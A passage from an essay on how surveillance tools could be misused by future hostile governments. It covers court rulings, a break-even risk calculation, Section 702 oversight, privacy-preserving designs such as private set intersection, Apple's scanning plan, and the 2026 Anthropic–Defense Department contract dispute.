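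The government argued that a couple of hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to share it with Google. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the court rejected this by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy by doing ordinary things with a phone. The majority thought even a brief extract deserved protection, especially when police could choose it from an "all-encompassing database". Justice Samuel Alito, who had written the *Clapper* decision, dissented.

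The justices sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether this geofence warrant was reasonable, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains. They did not ban such warrants, and they did not decide whether police need a warrant to buy location data from a broker or whether the same protection covers a year of license plate readings taken on public streets.

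Courts accepted much of the argument about stored records when deciding what counts as a search, in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, but largely excluded it when deciding who may sue, in *Laird* and *Clapper*. Chatrie could challenge the search because prosecutors used the results against him. But a government that uses location records to find critics and then has them sacked, or leaks their secrets, may never have to tell a judge where it got the information.

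### What a future government could still use

| Court | When someone can complain | What it can catch early | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | When a secret surveillance law could apply to them and remedies at home are weak | A system without independent control | A system with good controls that a later government dismantles |
| German Federal Constitutional Court | Sometimes before officials have applied the law | A power that is too broad, even if nobody has used it | Powerful software under a narrow law that a later majority widens |
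| US Supreme Court | When they can show actual or imminent harm, as a defendant facing the evidence can | Very little before a search | Stored data, and searches that stay secret |

A court that hears complaints early may still rule too late. In 2017 and 2018, Polish activists and lawyers complained to the European Court of Human Rights about surveillance laws that the governing party had widened in 2016. The court ruled in their favour in May 2024, five months after that party left office. A hostile government may also ignore the court's rulings. By the time the court decided *Podchasov*, the Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, had expelled Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia had stopped cooperating with the court.

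A judgment offers more lasting protection when the government complies by deleting data. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain could not indefinitely keep the fingerprints and DNA of people it had never convicted. Parliament changed the law in 2012, and the authorities then removed more than 1.7 million DNA profiles from the national database. A later government could repeal that law, but it would have to collect the DNA again.

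## How should future misuse be weighed against present benefits?

Even if no court ever hears the driver's complaint, the invented city's council has to decide whether the cameras are worth having. It must weigh the stolen cars police recover this year against the small chance that a hostile government will later inherit the cameras. Nobody can make this comparison with exact numbers, but a rough calculation can still show which facts would change the decision.

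### A break-even calculation

Let *b* be the tool's yearly benefit, minus its running costs and the harm from mistakes and present misuse. Let *p* be the chance in any one year that the tool comes under hostile control, and *T* the number of years the tool lasts. Let *H* be the harm hostile controllers would do with the tool beyond what they could have done without it, measured in the same units as *b*.

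If p is the same every year, the chance of hostile control at some point in the tool's life is:

1 − (1 − p)^T

Suppose a surveillance tool lasts 30 years, provides a benefit b each year, and has a yearly chance p of being turned to misuse that would cause total harm H. The chance that this happens within the 30 years is about 14% if p is 0.5%, and about 45% if p is 2%. The expected harm is that chance multiplied by H, and the total benefit is 30b. The two are equal when H is about 215 times b at the lower risk, and about 66 times b at the higher risk.

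Suppose the cameras are worth $1 million a year. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the cameras' benefit is equivalent to preventing one death every 13 years. At a p of 0.5%, the cameras would do more harm than good if a hostile government used them to cause more than about 16 deaths that it could not otherwise have caused. At a p of 2%, five such deaths would be enough.

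These calculations ignore discounting, which gives less weight to later benefits and harms, and assume that residents keep receiving the benefits after a takeover. If the benefits stop at that point, the tool's lifespan no longer matters. Each year before a takeover, the tool brings a benefit of b and an expected harm of p × H, so it is worth keeping as long as b is greater than p × H. The break-even value of H is b ÷ p, which is 200b when p is 0.5% and 50b when p is 2%.

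The result depends heavily on whether the regime could build its own cameras. Suppose it would rule for 15 years and the city's cameras would let it do 20b of added harm a year. If it could never replace them, H would be 300b. If it could replace them in three years, inheriting them would give it only a three-year head start, and H would be 60b. But it could not recreate old plate readings, and if these allowed another 40b of harm, H would be 100b.

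| What the regime could do without the city's system | H | Worth having if p is 0.5%? (limit 215b) | Worth having if p is 2%? (limit 66b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build its own cameras | 300b | No | No |
| Build its own cameras in three years | 60b | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
| Build its own cameras in three years, but not recreate old readings | 100b | Yes | No |

### How often do democracies break down?

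The best data on p concern the collapse of democracies. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg asks thousands of experts to rate countries' institutions. From these ratings, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies at the end of 2025, down from a peak of 95 in 2016. Many countries are close to the dividing line, so the true number for 2025 could be from 74 to 95.

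The net fall of eight understates how many democracies failed, because other countries became democratic in the same years. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) counts 40 failures between 2000 and 2018 by V-Dem's classification and 22 by that of Polity, an older index. With roughly 90 democracies in the world at any time, about 2.3% or 1.3% failed each year. A p of 2% is therefore realistic for an average democracy.

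Some critics think V-Dem's experts are too gloomy. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) looked at more objective signs, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline. They suspect that experts who keep hearing that democracy is in retreat mark down the countries they rate.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested this suspicion on 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. They asked half of the experts about the world before asking about their own country. Thinking about the world first made this half more pessimistic about their country's restaurants. But they rated their country's recent trend at 0.31 on a scale from 0 (much worse) to 1 (much better), compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

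This is somewhat reassuring, but changing the order of the questions is a weak test, because experts who have read about democratic decline for ten years don't forget it when a survey asks about their own country first. The researchers also work with V-Dem. V-Dem's steering committee is more cautious than its annual report, and the release statement for the 2025 data says that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015.

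Rich, long-established democracies fail much less often than average. Treisman estimated each country's risk from its income, economic growth, years of democracy and similar facts. For the United States, the yearly risk of ceasing to be a democracy was 0.04% using Polity's data and 0.07% using V-Dem's. The yearly risk of losing the rating "free" from the research group Freedom House was 0.6%. Over 30 years, these figures imply a risk of between 1% and 17%, depending on the measure. *Why Democracies Survive*, an essay that examines breakdowns between 1920 and 2019, also predicts that affluent democracies will endure.

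A model of this kind accounts for a country's circumstances but not for the intentions of the people about to govern it. Treisman's figures imply that Germany's risk in 1932, the year before Hitler took power, was only about 5%. Treisman also notes that no democracy had failed with an income per person above about $26,000, or after more than 52 years, but this excludes foreign occupations, such as that of the Netherlands in 1940. In V-Dem's data, which go back to 1789, no country's liberal-democracy score has fallen further in one year than the Dutch score did then.

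The United States has also changed since Treisman wrote. Its V-Dem score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 36 of the more than 25,000 yearly scores in V-Dem's records fell further from the previous year's. V-Dem still classes the country as a democracy, though no longer a liberal one. Its election ratings barely moved, but experts score elections only when one takes place, so those ratings still describe the 2024 election.

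Nord and colleagues warn that a democracy that starts to become more autocratic is more likely to break down than to survive. Of the 44 countries now becoming more autocratic, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those have already broken down. That 54% share is a poor guide to the risk in the United States, because countries leave the list once their decline ends. South Korea left after defending its democracy, and Türkiye left earlier, after it had become a stable autocracy.

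Democratic breakdown is only a rough measure of hostile control, because a hostile mayor in a working democracy or a foreign hacker could also take control of a surveillance tool. But breakdown is the case that worries Snowden most. Treisman found that coups have become rarer, and that elected leaders who undermine democracy from within now cause more breakdowns than coups do. Such leaders already control the state's surveillance tools, so there may be no obvious last moment to switch the tools off.

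For a rich, old democracy, a p of 0.5% is a reasonable starting point. It is higher than most of Treisman's estimates for the United States, to allow for recent events and the possibility of invasion, but well below the rate for democracies in general.

### When a choice can't be undone

The break-even test considers only whether to buy the cameras now, but the council could also wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, writing about the development of wild land, showed that waiting can have value when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming. The same reasoning applies to surveillance tools.

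Suppose H is 80b, and the council believes that p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% and that five years of national politics will reveal which is right. If the risk is low, the cameras are worth 0.92b a year after subtracting expected harm. If it is high, the expected harm exceeds the benefit by 0.52b a year. The average is a gain of 0.2b a year, so buying the cameras looks sensible.

| Choice | Expected gain over 30 years |
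|---|---|
| Buy now, with no way to remove the cameras | 6b |
| Wait five years, then buy only if the risk is low | 11.5b |
| Buy now, then remove the cameras after five years if the risk is high | 12.5b |

If the cameras are permanent, waiting is much better than buying now, even though buying now would still do more good than harm on average. If the city can remove them, it should buy at once. The ability to remove them is worth 6.5b, or six and a half years of benefits, so it is worth gathering a lot of evidence on premise 4, that removal is hard. The cities that cancelled their camera contracts in 2026 are a good reason to think a rented network is closer to the third row than the first.

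The example assumes that the warning comes early enough to act on. If the council doesn't learn that the risk was high until a hostile government takes office, it gains nothing by waiting and loses five years of recovered cars. Most of the 2026 cancellations followed reports of misuse, so councils may well notice the risk late.

The time available to learn may also shrink if AI speeds up events. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the Cuban missile crisis at ten times the speed, which would have given President Kennedy and his advisers about 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part, later wrote that a decision made in 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

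Irreversible harm raises H as well as the value of waiting. If a hostile government could use the tool to stay in power permanently, H would have no obvious upper limit, and even a tiny p would rule the tool out. But someone could use the same reasoning to defend any tool that slightly reduced the risk of human extinction. A huge harm should therefore count only to the extent that there is evidence this tool would help cause it. A few hundred plate readers would contribute very little to permanent rule.

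### Objections to the calculation

Almost any powerful institution could fall into hostile hands, so a critic can object that the argument implies we should abolish armies too. Armies are a well-documented danger to democracy. Coups caused 44% of the democratic breakdowns in Treisman's count, which is based on Polity's data. Democracies respond by restricting their armies. The US Constitution, for example, forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Costa Rica went further and abolished its army after a civil war in 1948, and V-Dem still rates it a liberal democracy.

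Most countries keep an army because its benefit, b, is very large. An army can also lower the probability of misuse, p, by deterring an invader, which a camera network can't do. Under this argument, a dangerous institution is justified if its benefits outweigh the expected harm from misuse, so institutions that bring small benefits are harder to justify.

H includes only added harm, so it already accounts for the objection that a tyrant would build the tool anyway. How much that possibility lowers H depends on how fast the tyrant takes over. Nord and colleagues report that countries in the current wave have typically taken about a decade to decline as far as the United States did in 2025. A leader who needs ten years to dismantle democracy has plenty of time to buy cameras, so inheriting them adds little harm. But after a coup or an invasion, a three-year head start could cover the period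 when opponents still have a chance to organise.

A third objection is that the tyranny Snowden warned of in 2013 has not arrived. Ball, who believes AI has now made the danger real, concedes that mass surveillance has so far been "the dog that never barked". London is full of cameras, and life there has gone on much as before. In a reply Ball quotes, the philosopher Seth Lazar says he thinks people have kept their freedoms through "the good fortune of incompetence", because governments could not use what they collected.

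If p, the yearly chance of a hostile takeover, is 0.5%, there is a 94% chance of getting through 13 years without one. If p is 2%, the chance is still 77%, so 13 quiet years are only weak evidence for the lower estimate over the higher one. They are stronger evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, which would have left only a one-in-four chance of such a long quiet period. Snowden's prediction named no date, so it is hard to refute but gives a council little to plan with.

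The most serious objection is that all these probabilities are guesses. Treisman's highest estimate for the United States is about 30,000 times the lowest, which uses an index based on whether a country holds competitive elections. H may be even harder to estimate, since historians still can't establish how many more Dutch Jews died because of registration.

A council that buys the cameras without considering the risk is in effect treating p as zero. It can instead ask how high p would have to be to change the decision. If members think H is about 500b, they should buy only if they believe p is below 0.2%. They may find it easier to agree on whether p is below that threshold than on its exact value.

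Comparing two versions of the same tool is easier still. Suppose that keeping plate readings for a week instead of a year would lose 5% of the yearly benefit but reduce H by 40b. The shorter period is better if p is above 0.125%. Two people who estimate p at 0.5% and 2% would disagree about whether to buy some systems, but both would choose to delete the readings after a week.

### How much crime does surveillance prevent?

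The calculation also requires a fair estimate of the present benefit, b. Police forces and suppliers often count the investigations in which officers used a camera, but that count doesn't show how many of those cases officers would have solved without one. Comparing similar places with and without the technology gives better evidence.

In *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), the criminologist Eric Piza and three colleagues combined 76 comparisons between places with cameras and similar places without them. Crime fell by about 13% in the places with cameras relative to those without. The effect was larger where staff actively watched the screens, and largest in car parks. They found no significant effect on violent crime.

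Gustav Alexandrie's *Surveillance cameras and crime* (2017) reviewed only randomised and natural experiments, which make it easier to separate the effect of cameras from that of other changes. In these studies, crime fell by 24–28% on public streets and in city-centre underground stations, but not in car parks. The two reviews differ on where cameras work best, so a council can't assume that results from one place will hold in another. But both found that cameras can prevent crime, and a 13% reduction would be worth a lot in a city with many thefts.

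The evidence for plate readers is thinner. In a randomised experiment published in 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues sent police cars with plate readers to some of 30 crime hot spots in two neighbouring parts of Virginia. The patrols did not reduce car theft or crime in general. But the experiment used a few mobile readers, whereas Flock's customers use networks of fixed cameras that store readings for later investigations. Those networks might help solve crimes without deterring them, and Woodburn's officers credited theirs with arrests.

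Some of the best evidence that any surveillance tool brings benefits comes from Denmark's DNA register. In 2005 Denmark began adding many more suspects to it. Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Jennifer Doleac and Rasmus Landersø (2021) compared people charged shortly before and after the change. Being on the register made offenders up to 42% less likely to be convicted of another crime within a year, even though it also made them easier to catch. This benefited their potential victims and perhaps the offenders themselves, who were more likely to stay in education.

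These findings are strong evidence that b is not negligible, but they don't support every feature of a system. An alert for a stolen car needs only the current reading, while solving a burglary may need last week's. Neither requires a year of everyone's journeys, so limits that remove much of the added harm may still preserve much of the benefit.

### Could it be dangerous to lack the capacity?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much more ambitious case for surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a bomb from glass, metal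 and a battery.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at preventing it. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and countries can't reliably solve global problems together. A few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

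The threat of punishment won't stop people who want to cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Persuading half of them to change their minds might reduce the risk from easy-to-use weapons by only 5–10%, because a handful could still do enormous damage. Bostrom concludes that a general defence would require police to watch people closely enough to stop an attack while someone is preparing it.

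Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI checks the recordings as they arrive and forwards anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone. If the tags cost about $140 per person a year, the whole system would cost less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom adds that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before anyone invented the weapon. Latent capacity could therefore count in favor of a surveillance system that nobody yet needs, because of what it would later prevent. In the model, let *q* be the yearly chance of a catastrophe that the tool would stop, and *C* the harm of that catastrophe. The tool is worth having if b + qC is greater than pH. If the catastrophe would be ten times as bad as hostile control, the tool would break even without any ordinary benefits when q is a tenth of p.

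Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, he says the case for surveillance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He also told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

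The essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* disputes the premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological progress is not inevitable. Bostrom's estimate of one person in a million is a guess, and the conclusion depends heavily on how many of those people would also have the skill and patience to act.

Narrower measures could also prevent some of these disasters at a much lower H. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, and restricting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine. He doesn't think these measures are enough, because they would protect people only from dangers someone had foreseen, but they would not give a future dictator a recording of everybody's life.

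Bostrom warns that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" creates a risk even if its builders never intend to use it that way. That risk is especially serious for the panopticon, which would have to operate in every country, including those already under hostile control. The panopticon could also make a worldwide dictatorship very hard to overthrow. If such a dictatorship would be as bad as the catastrophe the system was meant to prevent, H would equal C, and q would have to be about as large as p to justify building it.

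Nobody has good estimates of either number. But a surveillance system should be credited with this kind of benefit only if it would help stop such an attack. A plate-reader network in one city would be very unlikely to detect someone making a weapon in a garage, so its supporters have to justify it by the stolen cars it helps recover and the crimes it helps solve.

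## Can law or design keep a tool to its purpose?

The invented city could keep most of the benefit of its cameras and still reduce H by restricting what anyone can do with them. Some restrictions are rules, such as requiring a warrant for each search. Others are built into the system, such as software that deletes every reading after a week. Since the danger comes from later controllers, the council can test each safeguard by asking what the person running the system would have to do to remove it, and how long that would take. A hostile mayor with a majority on the council could repeal an ordinance in an evening. The mayor could stop the deletions just as quickly, but could not recover the readings already deleted.

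A safeguard that fails this survival test can still be worth having. Warrants and audits restrain careless, nosy or jealous officers as long as their superiors want the rules obeyed.

### Eighteen years of rules under Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a good test of what rules can do because so many apply to it. House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026) calls it the country's "most overseen" foreign intelligence tool and says it contributes to 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing.

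Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, lets intelligence agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the agencies' procedures once a year instead of issuing an order for each person. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

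When an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI receives part of the collection and can search it for an American's name or phone number without a warrant. Under the legal standard described in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), the agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and avoid bringing up other material unnecessarily.

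From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers found a growing number of searches that broke the rules. Agents ran many names at once on a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. The FBI's software also included Section 702 data unless the user opted out, so some agents searched it without realising. The FBI improperly looked up people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. According to a court ruling released in May 2023, the FBI made 278,000 improper searches over several years (Siddiqui, 2023). The FBI blamed a misunderstanding between its employees and Justice Department lawyers (Anchorage Daily News, 2023).

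In 2021 the FBI changed the software so that users had to opt in, and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. In April 2024 Congress wrote these and other FBI measures into law and added new ones. A lawyer or supervisor must now approve almost every search for an American. With a few exceptions, the FBI may no longer search the data solely for evidence of a crime. Congress also ordered the Justice Department to audit every search the FBI labels as being for an American.

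| Period | What reviewers checked | Improper searches |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | A sample of 2,159 | 18% |
| July 2021 to March 2022 | A sample of 558 | 4% |
| 2022 and 2023 | A fraction of all searches | Several thousand |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | All 9,089 labelled as being for Americans | 127 (1.4%) |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because the first two samples included data collected under other parts of the Act and tested only the legal standard. In the last period, 68 searches failed that standard, 37 of them only because of typing errors. The improvement is still large. Approval by the FBI's lawyers especially reduced improper batch searches. Batches had produced tens of thousands of improper searches from 2019 to 2021, but once the lawyers had to approve every batch, reviewers found only two batch searches that failed the standard.

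The rules may also have made agents too cautious. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that, by the official count, the FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Several officials told the inspector general they were very worried that agents were avoiding necessary searches and might miss a threat.

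The audits could cover only searches that the FBI recorded. In August 2024 the Justice Department learned of a filter in the FBI's software that let agents pick out people in contact with a target and read their messages. The FBI had not logged these searches or required approval for them. The department reported switching the filter off in early 2025. But the Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026), citing press accounts of a classified ruling, argues that the FBI went on using a similar tool and that the NSA and CIA had such tools too. Glenn Gerstell, the NSA's former top lawyer, told CyberScoop that most of the uncounted searches would probably have been lawful, since they drew on results agents had already obtained properly, but he conceded that nobody has the data to check. The yearly counts for 2024 and 2025 are therefore too low by an unknown amount.

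That gap arose without a hostile controller, and many of the people who would oversee a hostile one work for the same government. The FBI's internal audit office was short of more than a dozen staff when it lost its senior post in 2025. The Justice Department's duty to audit every search for an American was due to end by 20 April 2026. The 2024 law bars political appointees from approving sensitive searches, but the FBI counts only its director as a political appointee. The deputy director approves searches about politicians and journalists. The ban therefore did not cover Dan Bongino, who took that post in March 2025 without having been a career FBI employee. The inspector general found no breach of the ban, but the ban would not stop a president from making an ally deputy director.

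### What happened when the law expired

An expiry date is harder for a hostile government to defeat than most rules, because the government has to win a vote to keep the surveillance power. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after several short extensions. According to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Democratic support for renewal had collapsed when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing-finance official, to lead the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. The deadline let Congress respond to a change in who would control the tool.

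Collection continued anyway. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they expire. The court had approved a year of surveillance in March, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to help risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Brennan Center for Justice notes that when Yahoo refused during a similar lapse in 2008, the court ordered it to comply. Two senior Republican senators have urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

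If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target once the existing orders run out. In November 2026 supporters hoped to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress took office. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that waiting would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want major reforms first, above all a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include Section 702 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

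A warrant requirement would give the decision to a judge, whom the FBI cannot dismiss. That is better than asking a colleague, but agents would still have to recognise that they were running a search and go to the judge. They could use a filter to avoid the judge, just as they can use one to avoid a lawyer.

### Building the limit into the system

Schneier, in *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism*, thinks the US government no longer follows many of the laws on sharing and combining its databases. If so, Americans need some limits that work even when officials break the law.

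The most robust option is to collect less. Each of the city's cameras could compare a plate with the list of stolen cars and immediately discard the reading if there was no match. The police would no longer be able to look up past journeys, which sometimes helps them solve a burglary. A hostile mayor could have the software changed to store every reading, but would start with an empty archive.

If the city wants to keep some readings, it could store them on the cameras instead of in one database. Or it could encrypt the archive and split the key between the police and a court, so that neither could open it alone.

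A more elaborate option is *private set intersection*, which lets two bodies find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. Suppose a transport office runs the cameras and the police hold the list of stolen cars. The office shouldn't learn which cars the police want, and the police shouldn't learn who else drove past. They could proceed like this:

1. Both sides turn number plates into numbers by the same public rule. The two stolen cars become 11 and 20, and the three cars that passed the cameras become 7, 20 and 38.
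2. The police choose a secret power, say 3. They raise their numbers to that power, divide by 47 and keep the remainders. This turns 11 into 15 and 20 into 10, and they send 15 and 10 to the office.
3. The office does the same to those two numbers with its own secret power, say 5. It gets 43 and 31 and returns them in order.
4. The office also raises its own numbers to the power of 5, which gives remainders of 28, 5 and 30. It shuffles these and sends them to the police.
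5. The police raise them to the power of 3 and get 3, 31 and 22.
6. The number 31 is on both finished lists, so the police know that their second stolen car has passed a camera. They can then ask the office for the time and place.

The method works because raising a number to the power of 3 and then 5 gives the same result as doing it in the other order. With numbers this small, the police could easily work out the office's secret power and identify every car. Real systems use much larger numbers, which are meant to make this impractical.

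The table gives rough estimates of what each design would cost the city's police and how much it would delay a hostile mayor.

| Design | Cost to honest police | Delay for a hostile mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Discard plates that don't match | No searches of past journeys | A year to collect a year of readings |
| Delete after a week | Lost leads when victims report a crime late | The same, though the mayor inherits one week |
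| Store readings on each camera | Slower searches | About a month for one technician visiting ten cameras a day, or hours if the cameras allow remote access |
| Split the key with a court | A wait before each search, and a lost archive if either half is lost | Days if the court gives in, years if it resists |
| Private set intersection | More computing, and no browsing | Minutes to add a critic's plate to the list |

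Private set intersection, in the last row, protects ordinary drivers best while the police are honest. But it also hides the list from the transport office, which therefore can't see that someone has added a union organiser's car. The office can still count the entries, so it could refuse a list that suddenly grew from 500 cars to 50,000, but it would not notice one extra car.

The best-known technical limit on surveillance of private messages is end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys. It obstructs even police who have a warrant and good reasons, and users who lose their keys may lose their messages. Schneier argues that encryption protects people against mass surveillance but not against an agency that targets one person's phone. Encrypted messages still leave a record of who wrote to whom and when. A government that wanted to read everyone's messages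 would have to ban encrypted apps or make phones inspect messages before encrypting them.

### Scanning messages on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading photos to its iCloud storage service. Child-protection organisations would supply digital fingerprints of the images, and the phone would compare each photo with them using a form of private set intersection. Apple could see the matching photos only after an account had about 30 of them. An employee would check them before Apple made a report.

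The case for such scanning is strong. People who were abused as children suffer again when strangers pass the images around, and someone who collects them may be abusing a child now. American companies made about 36 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2023, most of them possible only because the companies could see what users sent, which encryption prevents. Matching known images also reveals far less than letting a company read everything.

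Fourteen security researchers, including Schneier and the cryptography pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, replied in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) that a phone can't determine what the fingerprints represent. Whoever controls the list could add the fingerprint of a banned leaflet or a protest photograph, and the phone would search for it in the same way. Users could not check the list, because publishing the images would be illegal and harmful. The researchers also warned that offenders could alter pictures to escape detection, and that governments would press for wider scanning once the system existed.

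Apple had anticipated some of this. It planned to use only fingerprints that organisations in at least two countries had supplied independently, to install the same list on every iPhone, and to refuse any government that asked it to scan for other content. In 2022 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical directors at Britain's cybersecurity and signals-intelligence agencies, likewise argued that independent child-protection groups could jointly control a list safely.

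These measures would make it hard for one corrupt official to add an image in secret, but they would do much less against a government that can openly order Apple to use a different list, because the two-country rule was only company policy.

Such a government could order Apple to write a scanner even if none existed, since iPhones already run whatever software Apple sends them. This reduces the harm that scanning adds. But a finished scanner on a billion phones would save the government months of development, and Apple could no longer object, as it did in 2016 when the FBI wanted help to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, that it would have to create dangerous software that did not exist. Apple postponed the scanning plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

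The European Commission proposed a law in May 2022 that would have let authorities order messaging companies to search for known and new images of child sexual abuse and for attempts to groom children, even in encrypted chats. Finding new images and grooming requires AI that judges content, which makes more mistakes than matching the digital fingerprints of known images and is easier to redirect to other purposes. In November 2023 the European Parliament voted to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages and to limit orders to people or groups under suspicion. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped compulsory scanning from its own version in November 2025. Its version would let companies continue to scan voluntarily and have the Commission consider later whether compulsory scanning was needed.

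By then, both institutions had rejected the most sweeping part of the proposal, though they still had to negotiate a joint text. The Council's review clause would fail the survival test on its own, because a later majority could bring back compulsory scanning, and companies that had scanned voluntarily in the meantime would already have the software.

### Deleting the data before a handover

If rules are easy to repeal and software is easy to change, a government could delete sensitive records before a hostile successor takes office. New York City planned for this when it began issuing identity cards in 2015, partly to help immigrants without legal status. The city kept copies of applicants' documents, but the law allowed it to destroy them at the end of 2016, and one of the law's sponsors said openly that this was in case a hostile Republican took office. After Trump's election, two state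 legislators sued to stop the deletion. A judge made the city keep the records during the case and didn't rule in its favour until April 2017, more than two months after the inauguration.

Deletion is even harder once a hostile government is in charge. On 27 March 1943, members of the Dutch resistance disguised as police set off explosives in Amsterdam's population registry. They destroyed about 15% of the records, and the Germans shot 12 of the attackers. A central office in The Hague held copies of identity-card records. British aircraft bombed it the following year, killing about 60 people.

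Emergency deletion can also be undemocratic. An outgoing mayor who wipes the police archive because the voters chose someone else may be protecting residents, but may also be hiding past abuse or sabotaging a lawful successor. Prosecutors may need the readings as evidence, and defendants may need them to show they were somewhere else at the time of a crime. A fixed schedule that deletes every reading after a week, whoever wins the election, avoids most of these problems and doesn't require anyone to recognise the danger in time.

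Sceptics are right that a determined government can repeal the rules and rebuild the camera network, but it cannot recreate old readings once they have been deleted. In the earlier calculation, deleting them would cut H from 100b to little more than 60b, though the cut would be smaller if the regime could buy phone locations instead. Deletion helps most against a sudden takeover, because a leader who dismantles a democracy slowly has time to build up a new archive.

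Logs and audits could give journalists, judges and voters evidence of what a hostile mayor had done, as Flock's logs did for immigration searches, though they wouldn't delay the mayor. A mayor who controls the only copy of the log can erase it, so the city should send a copy of each entry to someone outside its control, such as a state auditor. It should also exempt the log from the weekly deletion. The log would need protection too, since it lists every driver the police have looked up.

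## Should AI companies refuse surveillance that is lawful?

A city can restrict its own cameras, but the company that supplies the software can also forbid some uses in the contract or build a product that won't perform them. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought over whether a supplier may rule out lawful surveillance.

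### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. From March 2025 the defence department had its own versions, called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use them to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some intelligence. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) notes that the department did not treat these terms as a security risk at the time. The department granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

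That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all contracts for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from defence work. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

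Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

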